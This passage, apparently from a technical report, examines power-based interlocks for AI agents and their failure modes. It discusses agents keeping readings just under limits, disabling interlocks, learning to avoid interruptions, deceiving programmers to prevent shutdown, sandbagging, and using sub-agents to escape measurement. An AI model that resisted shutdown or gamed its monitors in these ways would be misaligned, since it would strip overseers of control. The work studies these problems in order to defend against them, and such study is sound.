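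Separate limits are easier to justify than a single limit on the total, because calculating a total requires deciding how many dollars a password is worth, which depends on what the password opens. But separate limits also allow the agent to reach the maximum in every category at once, and a well-funded agent with many servers and passwords may be much more dangerous than someone would expect from looking at each number separately.

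The counts don't measure persuasion. If the agent spends $150,000 on favours for local politicians, its influence goes up but the reading goes down, because its balance has shrunk. The counts don't measure knowledge either. An agent that discovers a flaw in the bank's software has the same balance as before, although it could now take almost any sum. The counts also omit any copy that runs on a stranger's computer, because it doesn't appear in the owners' records.

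For money and servers, the interlock can act earlier if it sits where requests are approved. When the agent asks for an eleventh server, the interlock can stop the agent before the cloud provider supplies one. Designers could also have the interlock read projected holdings from the agent's planning world, if its contents are clear enough, and react to the balance the agent expects in a year. That reading would be only as accurate as the agent's forecast.

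### The measures compared

Counts and projected utility work well together because they fail in different circumstances. An agent that plans to win over the factory's directors may leave every count unchanged, but its projected utility rises if it expects their help to produce many more paperclips. If it collects servers that hardly affect its paperclip score, the server count rises but projected utility barely changes. Both measures take little compute. The others take more, and would need much more testing before anyone could rely on them to stop an agent.

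| Measure | What the interlock needs | What it can miss | Does it react before the agent gains the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected utility | The agent's reward function, world model and best plan | Power that adds little to the agent's own reward, or adds it late | Yes, once the agent finds a plan and thinks it likely enough to succeed |
| POWER, with perfect planning | A world model, many reward functions and a near-perfect plan for each | Differences near the top of the scale, and power that none of the chosen goals reward | Yes, possibly years too early |
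| POWER, with the best plans the agent knows | The same reward functions, and tests of how well the agent plans for them | Plans that the tests fail to bring out | Yes, when the agent learns a plan that serves many goals |
| Change in attainable utility | A world model, some auxiliary goals and a baseline | Growth in small steps, and power that the agent places in a sub-agent | Yes, just before the action, if the comparison looks far enough ahead |
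| Empowerment | A list of actions, a set of sensors and a model that connects them | Effects that the sensors don't register, and how much any effect matters | Only within the next n steps |
| Counts of money, computers, access and copies | Records from banks, cloud providers and access systems | Persuasion, knowledge and anything outside the records | Only if the interlock checks requests before anyone grants them, or reads a forecast |
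| Test scores | A set of tests and an agent that tries its best on them | Money, access and allies | Sometimes, if the agent's skill improves before it gains anything else |

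## Could an agent stay just under the limit?

Holtman's planner can't aim for a reading just below the limit, because its planning world contains neither the interlock nor the limit, but an agent that takes the interlock into account when planning can. In the small factory example, where the discount factor is 0.9 and the limit is 300, suppose such an agent has three plans. It can continue ordinary work, worth 100 points, or build the big factory, worth 590. The third plan is to take over a smaller factory that is ready to run and makes 29 clips a step, which is worth 290 now and at every later step.

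The designers have to be careful about what the interlock reads. If it read a forecast that took the interlock into account, the reading would go round in a circle. The big factory is worth 590 if nothing stops it, so the interlock stops it, so it is worth nothing, so the interlock has no reason to stop it. Suppose therefore that the interlock values the plan the agent has chosen, using a model that leaves the interlock out:

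| Plan | Interlock's reading | What a factual planner expects | What a counterfactual planner expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Smaller factory | 290 | 290 | 290 |
| Big factory | 590 | 0 | 590 |

The factual planner chooses the smaller factory and the interlock lets it run, but the counterfactual planner chooses the larger one and the interlock stops it before it starts building.

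The factual planner looks better behaved, but as with a constraint, its owners never learn that it found the bigger plan. They see only a steady 290, which they would also see if it had got the smaller factory by threatening the previous owner.

An interlock that measured the value of the agent's best available plan, whether or not the agent chose it, would read 590 in either case. A factual planner could then keep running only if the big factory were not one of its options. It might let a rival buy the building plot, which would actually reduce its power. Or it might stop searching for plans before finding the big factory, in which case the low reading would be weak evidence that it had little power.

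The agent may also try to disable the interlock, which is worse than staying under the limit. Holtman notes that factual planning easily produces agents with an incentive to remove their interlocks. Suppose the agent must give up 100 points to make the attempt, and is stopped if it fails. Success is worth 490 points, so the agent chooses the smaller factory, worth 290, only if it estimates its chance of success at below about 59%.

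### Why agents end up near the limit

An agent that maximises its score under a limit on power picks the best plan the limit allows. If more power means a higher score, that plan is at the limit or as close to it as any available plan gets. If the owners lowered the limit to 150, the agent would operate at 149. An agent whose goal needs little power may stay well below the limit, but it would do so without the limit too.

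Unlike a limit, a penalty subtracts points for every bit of power the agent takes. In an invented example, an agent earns 20√n points from n machines, and the machines are free. Under a limit of 100 machines, it has no reason to stop earlier, so it takes all 100, although the last one adds only about one point. Under a penalty of two points per machine, it stops at 25, because the twenty-sixth would add slightly less than two. But if a new market makes the machines ten times as profitable, the penalised agent takes 2,500, while the limit still holds at 100.

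Designers could get some of the effect of a penalty by keeping the limit secret. If they draw the limit at random from between 150 and 300, and the agent knows only the range, a plan with a reading of 200 has two chances in three of passing, so it is worth about 133 on average. A plan with a reading of 290 has one chance in fifteen and is worth about 19. The agent does best with a plan that has a reading of 150, which always passes. This works only on a factual planner, and only until the agent learns the limit.

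Errors in the gauge have the opposite effect. Suppose the gauge reads 20% too low for one plan in ten, so that a plan that should read 370 reads 296. An agent that can't take the interlock into account benefits from such an error one time in ten. But an agent that has twenty plans of this size, and can predict how each will read, has an 88% chance of finding at least one that gets through, and it will choose that one.

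### Growth in small steps

A limit on how much power may rise in one step, like the stepwise comparison used with attainable utility, does not limit the total increase. An agent whose power grows by 5% a step never trips a limit of 10% a step, but after 50 steps it has about 11.5 times the power it started with. A factual planner might choose 9.9%, which multiplies its power by about 112 over the same period. A factory that reinvests its profits can also grow like this without anyone, including the agent, considering the interlock.

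A stricter limit per step only delays this growth. At 1% a step, the agent needs about 245 steps to reach 11.5 times its original power. A second limit over a longer period, such as 50% in any 50 steps, would stop the agent that grows by 5% a step when it reaches its ninth step, but would still allow roughly the same elevenfold growth over 300 steps.

The rate of increase can be meaningless on a compressed scale. An agent that goes from 99 doors to 109 raises its POWER by less than 0.1%. Once POWER is above 0.91, it can't rise by 10%, because it can't exceed 1.

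The obvious response is to limit total growth from a fixed starting point. If the interlock trips when the reading reaches three times its first-day value, growth of 5% a step will trip it at step 23. The interlock can also use both limits, one on each step to catch sudden jumps and one on the total to catch slow growth.

The drawback is that the interlock eventually stops every agent that keeps improving. An honest factory that gets 1% better at each step trips it at step 111. Its owners must then decide whether to set a new starting point, which would permit another tripling. After two resets the agent may have nearly 27 times its original power, but only because people reviewed it twice and agreed, which is much better than it gaining that power without review. If the owners approve every reset without checking, the interlock is in effect only a limit on growth.

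### When training teaches an agent to avoid stops

Leaving the interlock out of the planning world works as long as the planner alone decides what the agent does. Many agents have no separate planner and learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. If the runs that the interlock stops earn less reward than the others, the algorithm may strengthen whatever behavior kept the other runs from being stopped, even if the agent has no notion of an interlock.

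*Enter the Matrix* (2017) demonstrates the problem with a toy agent that earns reward for staying in a blue cell, while an operator can press a button that moves it away. When the operator used the button during training, the agent eventually learned to leave the cell, walk to the button, disable it and come back. It lost a little reward on the detour but made up for the loss later. The paper proposes a remedy similar to Holtman's. After a press, the agent's inputs show it still in the blue cell while its real body moves elsewhere, so it learns to stay in the cell.

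Stops can distort an agent's learning even when the reward function is right and nobody tampers with anything. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. If half of the robot's outdoor work earns nothing, its average reward for that work is at most 0.5, so it learns to stay inside and sort.

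They called an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. In the long run, it must choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. To achieve this, they made interruptions change the agent's actions instead of its observations, as if the agent itself had decided to follow another policy for a while.

One of their proofs uses a simple version of the agent that settles for 290. In one room, an agent can earn 0.9 points a step. It can also earn 1 point by moving to a second room and 1 point for each step it stays there, but the overseers may force it to go back, which earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 points and staying in the first room is worth 1.8. If the overseers interrupt at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into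 account therefore stays in the first room, where it gives up a tenth of its reward and the overseers never have a reason to interrupt it.

Whether an agent learns to do this depends on a detail of the learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong compared two standard rules, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*. Both keep an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, and after every step they move the estimate towards a target:

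Q-learning target = reward + γ × estimate for the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × estimate for the next action actually taken

Suppose the estimates are correct for a world without interruptions. The agent moves to the second room, earns 1 point, and the overseers send it back. The best next action was to stay there, worth 2, so the Q-learning target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The agent instead went back, worth 1, so the Sarsa target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. By the same estimates, staying one more step in the first room is worth 1.9, so Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, learns from the interruption that moving is a mistake.

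Sarsa needs only a small change so that, whenever the overseers force an action, the rule calculates its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this "Safe Sarsa" and Q-learning are both safely interruptible under certain conditions. They also proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run such an agent. They offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it would lose reward.

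Their conditions don't fit a power-based interlock very well. The agent has to keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions can't be certain from the start, and their probability can approach 1 only as learning proceeds. Holtman's interlock always trips at the limit and stops the agent permanently, so an agent that trained with it would learn little about what lies above the limit. If the training software records a stop as the end of the run, the learning target includes no reward after the stop, and even a Q-learning agent learns that stops are bad. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that when several agents train together, interruptions may change the joint policy that a server learns for all of them.

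Researchers first attributed the difference between the two rules to Q-learning being *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn the best policy while following another one, and Sarsa being *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of what it actually does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, uses this distinction to explain which algorithms are safe in an environment where an agent can disable its off-switch. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this explanation isn't quite right, because one version of Sarsa is on-policy but ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning.

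Langlois and Everitt found that the objective the algorithm works towards is what matters. Algorithms that try out whole policies and keep those with the most total reward, such as evolution strategies, treat the interlock as part of the environment, and can learn to avoid it. The agent may steer towards situations in which it is freer to act, for instance by hiding from its overseers or disabling an off-switch in advance. Or it may choose actions that don't set off the interlock, as the agent at 290 does. They also mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions, although that filter was itself a trained system.

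The result for Q-learning is encouraging for interlocks because it holds even if the safeguard depends on the agent's policy. It would cover a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal workings and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied, so it would presumably also cover an interlock that reads the agent's plans. However, such an agent also doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself, because a broken arm, like a safeguard, changes what the agent's commands do, and the algorithm ignores both kinds of change.

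Developers commonly use policy gradient methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists these methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. A language model may also read about its own safeguards. In tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in 2025, some models deliberately gave wrong answers after reading that a high score would prevent their release.

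Holtman's agent is less exposed to this. Its prediction function is scored on the accuracy of its predictions, which a stop doesn't reduce. But a real agent can't search every policy, so engineers may well train a second network to suggest promising plans. If they train it on the reward collected in the real world, stops included, it will learn to suggest plans worth 290 and leave out those worth 590. The planner will still have no information about the interlock, but it won't receive the plans that would trip it.

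### Retuning until nothing trips

People can apply the same selection by hand. Suppose the interlock trips during a trial, and the engineers adjust the reward function and restart the agent after each stop until a month passes without one. They have then selected a version that the interlock doesn't stop. Its plans may be modest, or it may make the same sort of plans as before and the interlock may underestimate how much power they involve.

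The quiet month's value as evidence depends on how it came about. A forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, works through a similar problem with made-up numbers. Suppose only 10% of the AI systems a company trains are *aligned*, meaning roughly that they have the goals their makers intended. A test passes 90% of the aligned systems and fails 90% of the others. Out of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

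This holds if the company throws away each system that fails and trains a new one from a different idea, which would take between five and six attempts on average. It doesn't hold if the company keeps training a failing system until it passes. In the post's example, every misaligned system that fails is very similar to a misaligned one that passes, so the extra training probably turns the first into the second. The chance that the result is aligned is then still about 10%.

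Engineers with an interlock are in much the same position. If it trips and they make the smallest change that stops it tripping, they learn little from the next quiet month. They learn more if they find out what the agent was planning, scrap the design that led to that plan, and start again from a different one. That costs far more, and a company under pressure to get its factory running will be tempted by the small change.

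Starting again has limits. The post's author accepts that if only 1% of systems are aligned, and aligned ones are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a system is aligned to only 2%. One commenter expected the different ideas to succeed or fail together, so if alignment is hard, the fifth attempt would be little better than the first. Engineers also look at which designs nearly passed and try something similar next, which brings back some of the selection they wanted to avoid. The author thinks this does much less harm than training directly against the test, because machine learning researchers routinely choose between models this way and overfitting is much less of a problem.

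A second measure would help here. The engineers could tune the agent using only one measure, such as projected utility, and reserve the server counts and access records for a final check. If they then retune the agent to pass the final check too, that check is no longer an independent test.

### What an agent does once it cares about stops

Suppose selection has left an agent that behaves as if it prefers to keep running. Two sets of theorems describe what such an agent will do. *Corrigibility*, by Soares and colleagues, uses a three-step model in which the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its normal score if they don't press, and a fixed score for shutting down if they do. The paper proves that if the score for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some of its score to make a press less likely.

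Some invented numbers show where "too low" begins. Normal work is worth 100, and the chance of a press is 40%. By spending 10 points on misleading the programmers, the agent can cut that chance to 10%. If shutting down is worth 70, honesty gives an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88, and deception gives 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70, which is also 88. Below 70, deception pays. If misleading them costs only one point, deception pays whenever shutting down is worth less than 97. (If the score for shutting down is too high, the agent has reason to get the button pressed.)

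The first kind of influence is easier with a power-based interlock than with a human who has a stop button. People decide whether to press it for many reasons, and the agent can only guess at them. The interlock follows a published rule, so the agent can avoid a stop without deceiving anyone, just by picking a plan with a lower reading.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved more general results, which apply to agents whether or not they maximise an expected score. In his basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press if it meets certain conditions that look innocuous. One of these is that its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. Thornley then argues that an agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough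 to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed.

His third theorem is that an agent patient enough to be useful will give up reward now to influence whether somebody presses the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Suppose a stop ten steps from now would make the agent lose 100 points at that time. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would give up as much as 35 points today to avoid the stop, and with a factor of 0.99, as much as 90. So the kind of agent a company would want to run a factory, one that plans far ahead, would also go to the most trouble to keep its reading down.

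Designers can be sure that an agent won't do this only if they make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley looked briefly at the conditions and found none that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and that would clearly help if violated. Holtman's planner avoids the problem differently, because it has no preference about button presses to which the theorems could apply. Training it on interrupted runs could give it such a preference.

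Penalizing the agent for keeping the reading down wouldn't be a good repair. Soares and colleagues argue that if an agent already has a reason to deceive its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for unusual ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. Even if the agent's designers expect its search to fail, they have built a machine that looks for ways to defeat them. Soares and colleagues would rather build one that never starts the search. For an interlock, that means not counting stopped runs against the agent in training, so that it has nothing to gain from a low reading.

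## Would it help if the agent wanted to be stopped?

An agent that keeps its power reading low does so because it would lose something if it were stopped. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers making shutdown what an agent wants most. He starts from an objection to any safeguard that shuts a system down only once it reaches a dangerous level of ability. The objection is that by the time anybody notices the ability, the system may already be able to prevent its shutdown.

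This objection assumes that the agent would rather keep running. Conitzer instead proposes making shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal. An agent powerful enough to shut itself down would then do so, while a weaker one would do the useful work because it couldn't achieve its primary goal.

### Two sandboxes and an off switch

A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Conitzer puts the agent in a fairly weak sandbox inside a second one that is as strong as possible. A simple, fast and reliable off switch sits between the two. The agent works for people through a narrow channel, such as text messages.

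The inner sandbox should be weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability can use it to get out quickly. If the designers are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that triggers a shutdown when the agent visits it, and tell the agent about the page. If they are worried about manipulation, they can add puzzles about what people believe and intend, and let a correct solution open the inner sandbox. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating the staff, or the agent may try to manipulate the staff first.

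Nobody has to measure the agent's power while it runs, so the design needs no U_p and no set of goals to average over. The designers still have to judge how much power is too much, but they do so in advance, when they decide how hard to make the puzzles. Like a tripwire, the puzzles test for dangerous abilities. Because this agent wants to be stopped, it has a strong reason to pass the test rather than fail on purpose, as an agent that wanted to keep running might.

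The agent might waste its time trying to escape. Conitzer thinks designers can set things up so that it soon does better by giving up and working. In one version of his proposal, the operators promise to shut the agent down once it has finished a job. If shutdown is worth 1,000 points, the discount factor is 0.9 and the job takes ten steps, working is worth about 349 points. An escape attempt that takes one step is then worth making only if the agent gives it more than about a 6% chance of success. After a few failures, the agent's estimate should fall below that. For a job of twenty steps, the threshold is only about 1.5%, so an agent with long jobs would spend more time trying to escape.

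### Earlier versions

Another way to make an agent want to stop is to make all its rewards negative. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They considered AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, and a variant that knows its environment from the start. They defined death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. The agent receives no reward after that point, so death is worth zero.

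They proved that if all rewards are positive, the variant that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death, because death is worth zero, the worst possible result. If all rewards are negative, zero is the best possible result, so the agent takes such an action whenever it can. For example, if the programmers subtract 20 points from every step's reward in the small factory, running the factory is worth −100 instead of 100, while stopping is still worth zero.

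Martin and his co-authors tentatively suggested using this as a tripwire that needs no stated condition. The agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent is also dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

Another of their results suggests that the tripwire could become less sensitive over time. AIXI learns only from experiences it survives, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. An agent that has tried to shut itself down several times and failed might therefore conclude too early that it can't.

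In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal. Something prevents the agent from shutting down, and it works because its operators will remove this barrier in exchange for completed tasks. The operators might lock the shutdown button in a safe that can be opened only by cracking cryptographic codes. If the agent learns to hack, it will open the safe and press the button instead of using its new skill on people. Or the operators might order the agent not to shut down, so that it can shut down only if it learns to disobey.

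They argue that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as computer use below some threshold, and reward the agent in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. An agent can also finish with this goal, because once it has shut down it can't keep checking whether it succeeded. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it may keep recounting them and making spares until it competes with people for resources.

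An agent that wanted to be stopped could still try to disempower people first, so that nobody interferes. Goldstein and Robinson think a straightforward attempt at shutdown would be more reliable, since people might block an agent that was trying to seize power. This argument is weaker if the agent wants only a temporary shutdown, because it may first set up defences against people disabling it permanently while it is off.

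### Would it manipulate people into stopping it?

Soares and colleagues warned that agents that want to be shut down would manipulate people into shutting them down. Goldstein and Robinson split this warning into two concerns. The manipulation might hurt people, or people might shut the agent down so often that it is useless.

They reply that designers can learn from such failures, because the agent ends up switched off. Suppose an agent that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead, to get itself turned off. Its owners turn it off, then change the next version's environment so that misbehaving is less effective than doing the work. They could, for example, respond to misbehaviour with a *slow shutdown*, which reduces the agent's computing power until it can't cause trouble, without turning it fully off. If full shutdown then comes only after 21 steps, misbehaving earns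 about 109 points in the example above, much less than the 349 for finishing the job.

This reply works well for disturbing pictures. It is less convincing if the agent calculates that the fastest way to be switched off is to do serious damage, because people could suffer terrible harm before it first learns otherwise. The agent must also believe that its owners would use a slow shutdown in an emergency, when their instinct would be to cut the power immediately.

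Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, and giving deployed agents other goals. They accept that the deployed agents would then lack the tripwire.

### How the stop could go wrong

An agent that badly wants to shut down might do so by blowing up the world. Conitzer also worries that it might delay, perhaps to make large changes that help its plan or backup plans succeed. It might build other powerful AI systems to make sure it really has shut down. He proposes asking for a quick and graceful shutdown and making the off switch much easier to reach than any alternative. "Graceful" is hard to define precisely, though methods that limit side effects could help.

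The wording of the goal matters too. If the agent wants to press the button, it might find a way to do so without shutting down, and then keep pressing it. If it wants to be off, it might choose a destructive method. Conitzer suggests giving it the combined goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

Training may not produce this goal, however carefully designers word it. Conitzer describes an AI system that has already learned to complete every objective it receives. It might delay its shutdown until it had done the secondary task as well as possible, perhaps making major changes in the world along the way.

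The inner sandbox may also fail to test for a dangerous ability. If the agent can manipulate its users but can't solve any of the puzzles, it stays inside and does damage through the text channel. The web page might catch such an agent, since it could presumably persuade someone to visit the page. But Conitzer doesn't assume that designers will get every such judgement right.

Even a successful stop could do harm if it came late. An agent might work for years, and people might come to depend on it, before it finds a way to stop itself. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an agent either solves immediately or never solves.

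### What could be proved

Conitzer describes an AI system by a list of its abilities, which he calls a *capabilities vector*. In an invented example with scores for hacking and persuasion, a system with 8 for each might be dangerous, while 5 for each is enough to escape the inner sandbox. His informal theorem says that developers will never create a dangerous system if four things are true for every dangerous combination of abilities:

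- some combination that is lower in every ability is enough to escape the inner sandbox, as is every combination above it;
- developers at some point try a system between these two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger;
- that system immediately escapes and presses the button;
- developers then stop building stronger systems.

The proof is that the developers would have tried a system with scores of, say, 6 before building one with scores of 8. The system with the lower scores would have shut itself down, and they would have gone no further.

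Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and uses them to show what has to go right. The first assumption requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability. The second fails if one training run takes a system from 4 to 9. The theorem also assumes that each system's abilities are fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that becomes dangerous after its evaluation by learning on the job or receiving new tools.

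He also asks whether one could prove the weaker claim that adding a shutdown goal to other safeguards never makes things worse. One can't in general, because a powerful AI might have been good for us if it had kept running. But the shutdown goal can help even if the designers overlook a dangerous ability, since the system may first develop another ability that lets it bring about its own shutdown.

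### Raising the bar after each stop

The fourth assumption is that people won't raise the skill needed for shutdown too far, and it may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system needs a skill of 50 to leave the inner sandbox and 80 to manipulate the staff. The company's new model shuts itself down on its first morning, so the engineers make the puzzles harder, which raises the skill needed to leave to 60. A better model also shuts itself down, so they raise it to 70. A third increase, to 80, removes the safety margin, although no single change was large. The company can't get a more capable worker without raising this threshold.

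Conitzer thinks a restart might make sense if people have studied the stop and learned something that makes them comfortable proceeding. If they only make escape harder before restarting, the original failsafe was pointless. He fears an arms race over who will accept the most risk. Even developers who examine each stop and deal with its specific cause will probably encounter a dangerous ability they didn't anticipate.

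This is a problem for Goldstein and Robinson, who see the chance to adjust the environment and try again as an advantage. Making disturbing pictures a slower route to shutdown is safer than strengthening the lock on the safe. The first change leaves the safe as easy to crack as before, but with a stronger lock, the next agent will be a better hacker by the time it opens the safe.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

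In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley asks for agents that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of a shutdown button, which rules out eager agents as well as reluctant ones. His POST agents, which have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, are meant to meet this requirement. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown, or give up one clip to make an early shutdown less likely:

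| Choice | Clips if it runs for one step | Clips if it runs for two steps | Chance of running for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of clips resists shutdown. A POST agent ignores the chance of running longer. It compares the choices separately for each run length, and allowing shutdown yields one more clip at both lengths, so it allows shutdown.

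To train such an agent, Thornley would give it less reward for repeatedly choosing courses of the same length, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. It then learns to choose at random between different lengths. He thinks this should be easier to teach than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences.

A deployed agent that chose at random might sometimes resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent never considers any length impossible, so each of its real options includes some chance of every length. The agent then compares the options length by length, as in the table.

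With this method, it is clear whether the agent will resist shutdown only if resisting would require it to give something up. If the most convenient place for the agent to build a factory is on top of the agent's only off switch, it will build there without caring about the switch. Thornley therefore recommends having several ways to shut the agent down.

A stranger exception arises if resisting and surviving would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make ten clips in the second step. Resisting then looks better in the two-step column, so the comparison no longer settles the choice. Thornley expects the agent to resist very weakly here, because surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, resisting raises the agent's chance of surviving by only 0.01 percentage points.

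POST agents can still invest. Thornley compares earning a user $1 immediately with earning $3 one step later, when the agent may already be off. If a dollar counts equally in short and long runs, the agent adds up the results for the two lengths, gets 2 for earning immediately and 3 for waiting, and chooses to wait.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this kind of neutrality reduces performance too much. He discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on small boards, where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to be nearly neutral between game lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But a fully neutral agent extends the game only half the time, even when the longer game offers far more coins. If the short game is worth 1 coin and the long one 100, the agent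 averages 50.5 coins.

A deployed POST agent wouldn't toss a coin like this if Thornley is right about real choices. But it would perform worse in other ways. If a breakdown counts as a shutdown, for example, the agent wouldn't spend even one clip on maintenance whose only benefit was to keep it running. A factory's owners could arrange the maintenance themselves.

Thorstad doubts that such sacrifices are necessary. An agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to obey an urgent request to stop, because the request suggests that something terrible may happen if the agent continues. That is a good argument against making every agent neutral, but an interlock is meant for agents whose reward function may omit people's wishes.

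### Unaware, eager or neutral

Holtman's planner, which works out its plans as if no stop could affect it, has a third attitude to being stopped:

| Attitude to the stop | What it needs from training | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware in planning | Accurate predictions that respond to the planner's choices, and no training that counts stopped runs against it | It resists because resisting serves another part of its plan, or its predictions start to include its own hardware |
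| Eager | A lasting desire for one particular kind of shutdown | It does harm to get itself stopped, chooses a destructive shutdown, or becomes dangerous before it can reach the switch |
| Neutral | Random choice between lengths in training, and competent choices between uncertain options afterwards | It blocks the stop by accident, treats survival as evidence of power, or keeps some preference for running longer |

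Small training errors are probably most dangerous in the eager agent, because it has a strong goal that can end up slightly wrong. If it wants to press the button rather than to be off, it may put all its ability into staying on so that it can press again. A neutral agent with a slight remaining preference for longer runs might give up only a little to avoid being stopped.

Of the three agents, only the eager one decides when to stop, while the other two need a person or an interlock to stop them. A neutral agent should work well with a power-based interlock, because it ignores how its choice of plan affects the chance of being stopped. If it gives enough weight to long runs, it will choose the big factory worth 590 over the smaller one worth 290, and the interlock will shut it down.

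An agent that wanted to be stopped would be a bad match for some power-based interlocks. If the interlock trips when the agent acquires an eleventh server, the agent has a reason to acquire one. An interlock that monitors the agent's plans would be safer, since the agent might be able to trip it just by planning a takeover.

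## Could an agent's power escape the measure?

A power-based interlock can stop an agent only if it detects the agent's power. It may miss power that the agent puts into a *sub-agent*, a second system that the agent builds or directs to pursue its goal.

Holtman's defences around the agent's computer discourage it from rewriting its own software. The agent could still build a sub-agent that reasons better than it does, and the two could undergo the intelligence explosion that the interlock is meant to prevent. U_p covers both systems, since a paperclip earns the same reward whichever of them makes it. If the agent expects the pair to become very powerful, U_p passes the limit while the agent is still planning the sub-agent, and the interlock stops the agent before it finishes building the sub-agent.

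The riskier case is a sub-agent that becomes powerful later. Suppose the agent in the small factory, where the discount factor is 0.9 and the limit is 300, halts production for three steps to build a sub-agent that it expects to make 25 clips a step. The plan is worth about 182 points, against 100 for ordinary work, so the agent goes ahead. Once running, the sub-agent finds a way to make 60 clips a step. U_p jumps to 600 and the interlock stops the main agent, but the sub-agent keeps running.

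The sub-agent probably has no interlock of its own. The main agent built it to score well in a planning world without interlocks, where fitting one would be wasted effort. A prepared shutdown routine could order the sub-agent to stop, but this would work only if the sub-agent accepts orders. Holtman says that the general problem of stopping sub-agents in an emergency is unsolved, and notes that earlier work on corrigibility had identified it.

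### Armstrong's second robot

A sub-agent may not show up at all in measures of what the main agent itself could do. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of *Safely Interruptible Agents*, made this argument about attainable utility in 2020. In his simplest case, from a post called *Appendix*, a robot in a very long corridor earns one point for reaching a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters. If the robot steps into one, it can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

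To discourage this, the designers choose an auxiliary goal, a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. They penalise the robot whenever an action changes how well it could achieve that goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the red button is worth 100 points and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter and needs a third move to teleport, so its attainable utility is 100 × 0.9³, or 72.9. Moving one step closer would raise this to 81, and moving one step further away would lower it to 65.6. The penalty for either change is larger than any reward the robot could get from the blue button, so it zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

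But there are spare parts within reach, and the robot uses them to build a second robot beside it. While it builds, its own best route to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter, so its attainable utility stays at 72.9 and the measured change in its power is zero. Afterwards it does nothing forever, and because the change is measured against doing nothing, it remains zero. The second robot walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. The first robot benefits from this plan as long as building takes at least three turns less than walking.

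An interlock that tripped on a change of more than 5 would therefore never stop this robot. It would stop a robot that ignored the measure when planning, because that robot would have no reason to build anything and would walk straight towards the teleporter, changing the reading by 8.1 with its first step. U_p would also register the second robot, because the blue button yields points whichever robot presses it. If the corridor is 100 squares long and building takes ten turns, walking is worth at most 0.00003 points and sending the second robot is worth about 0.25.

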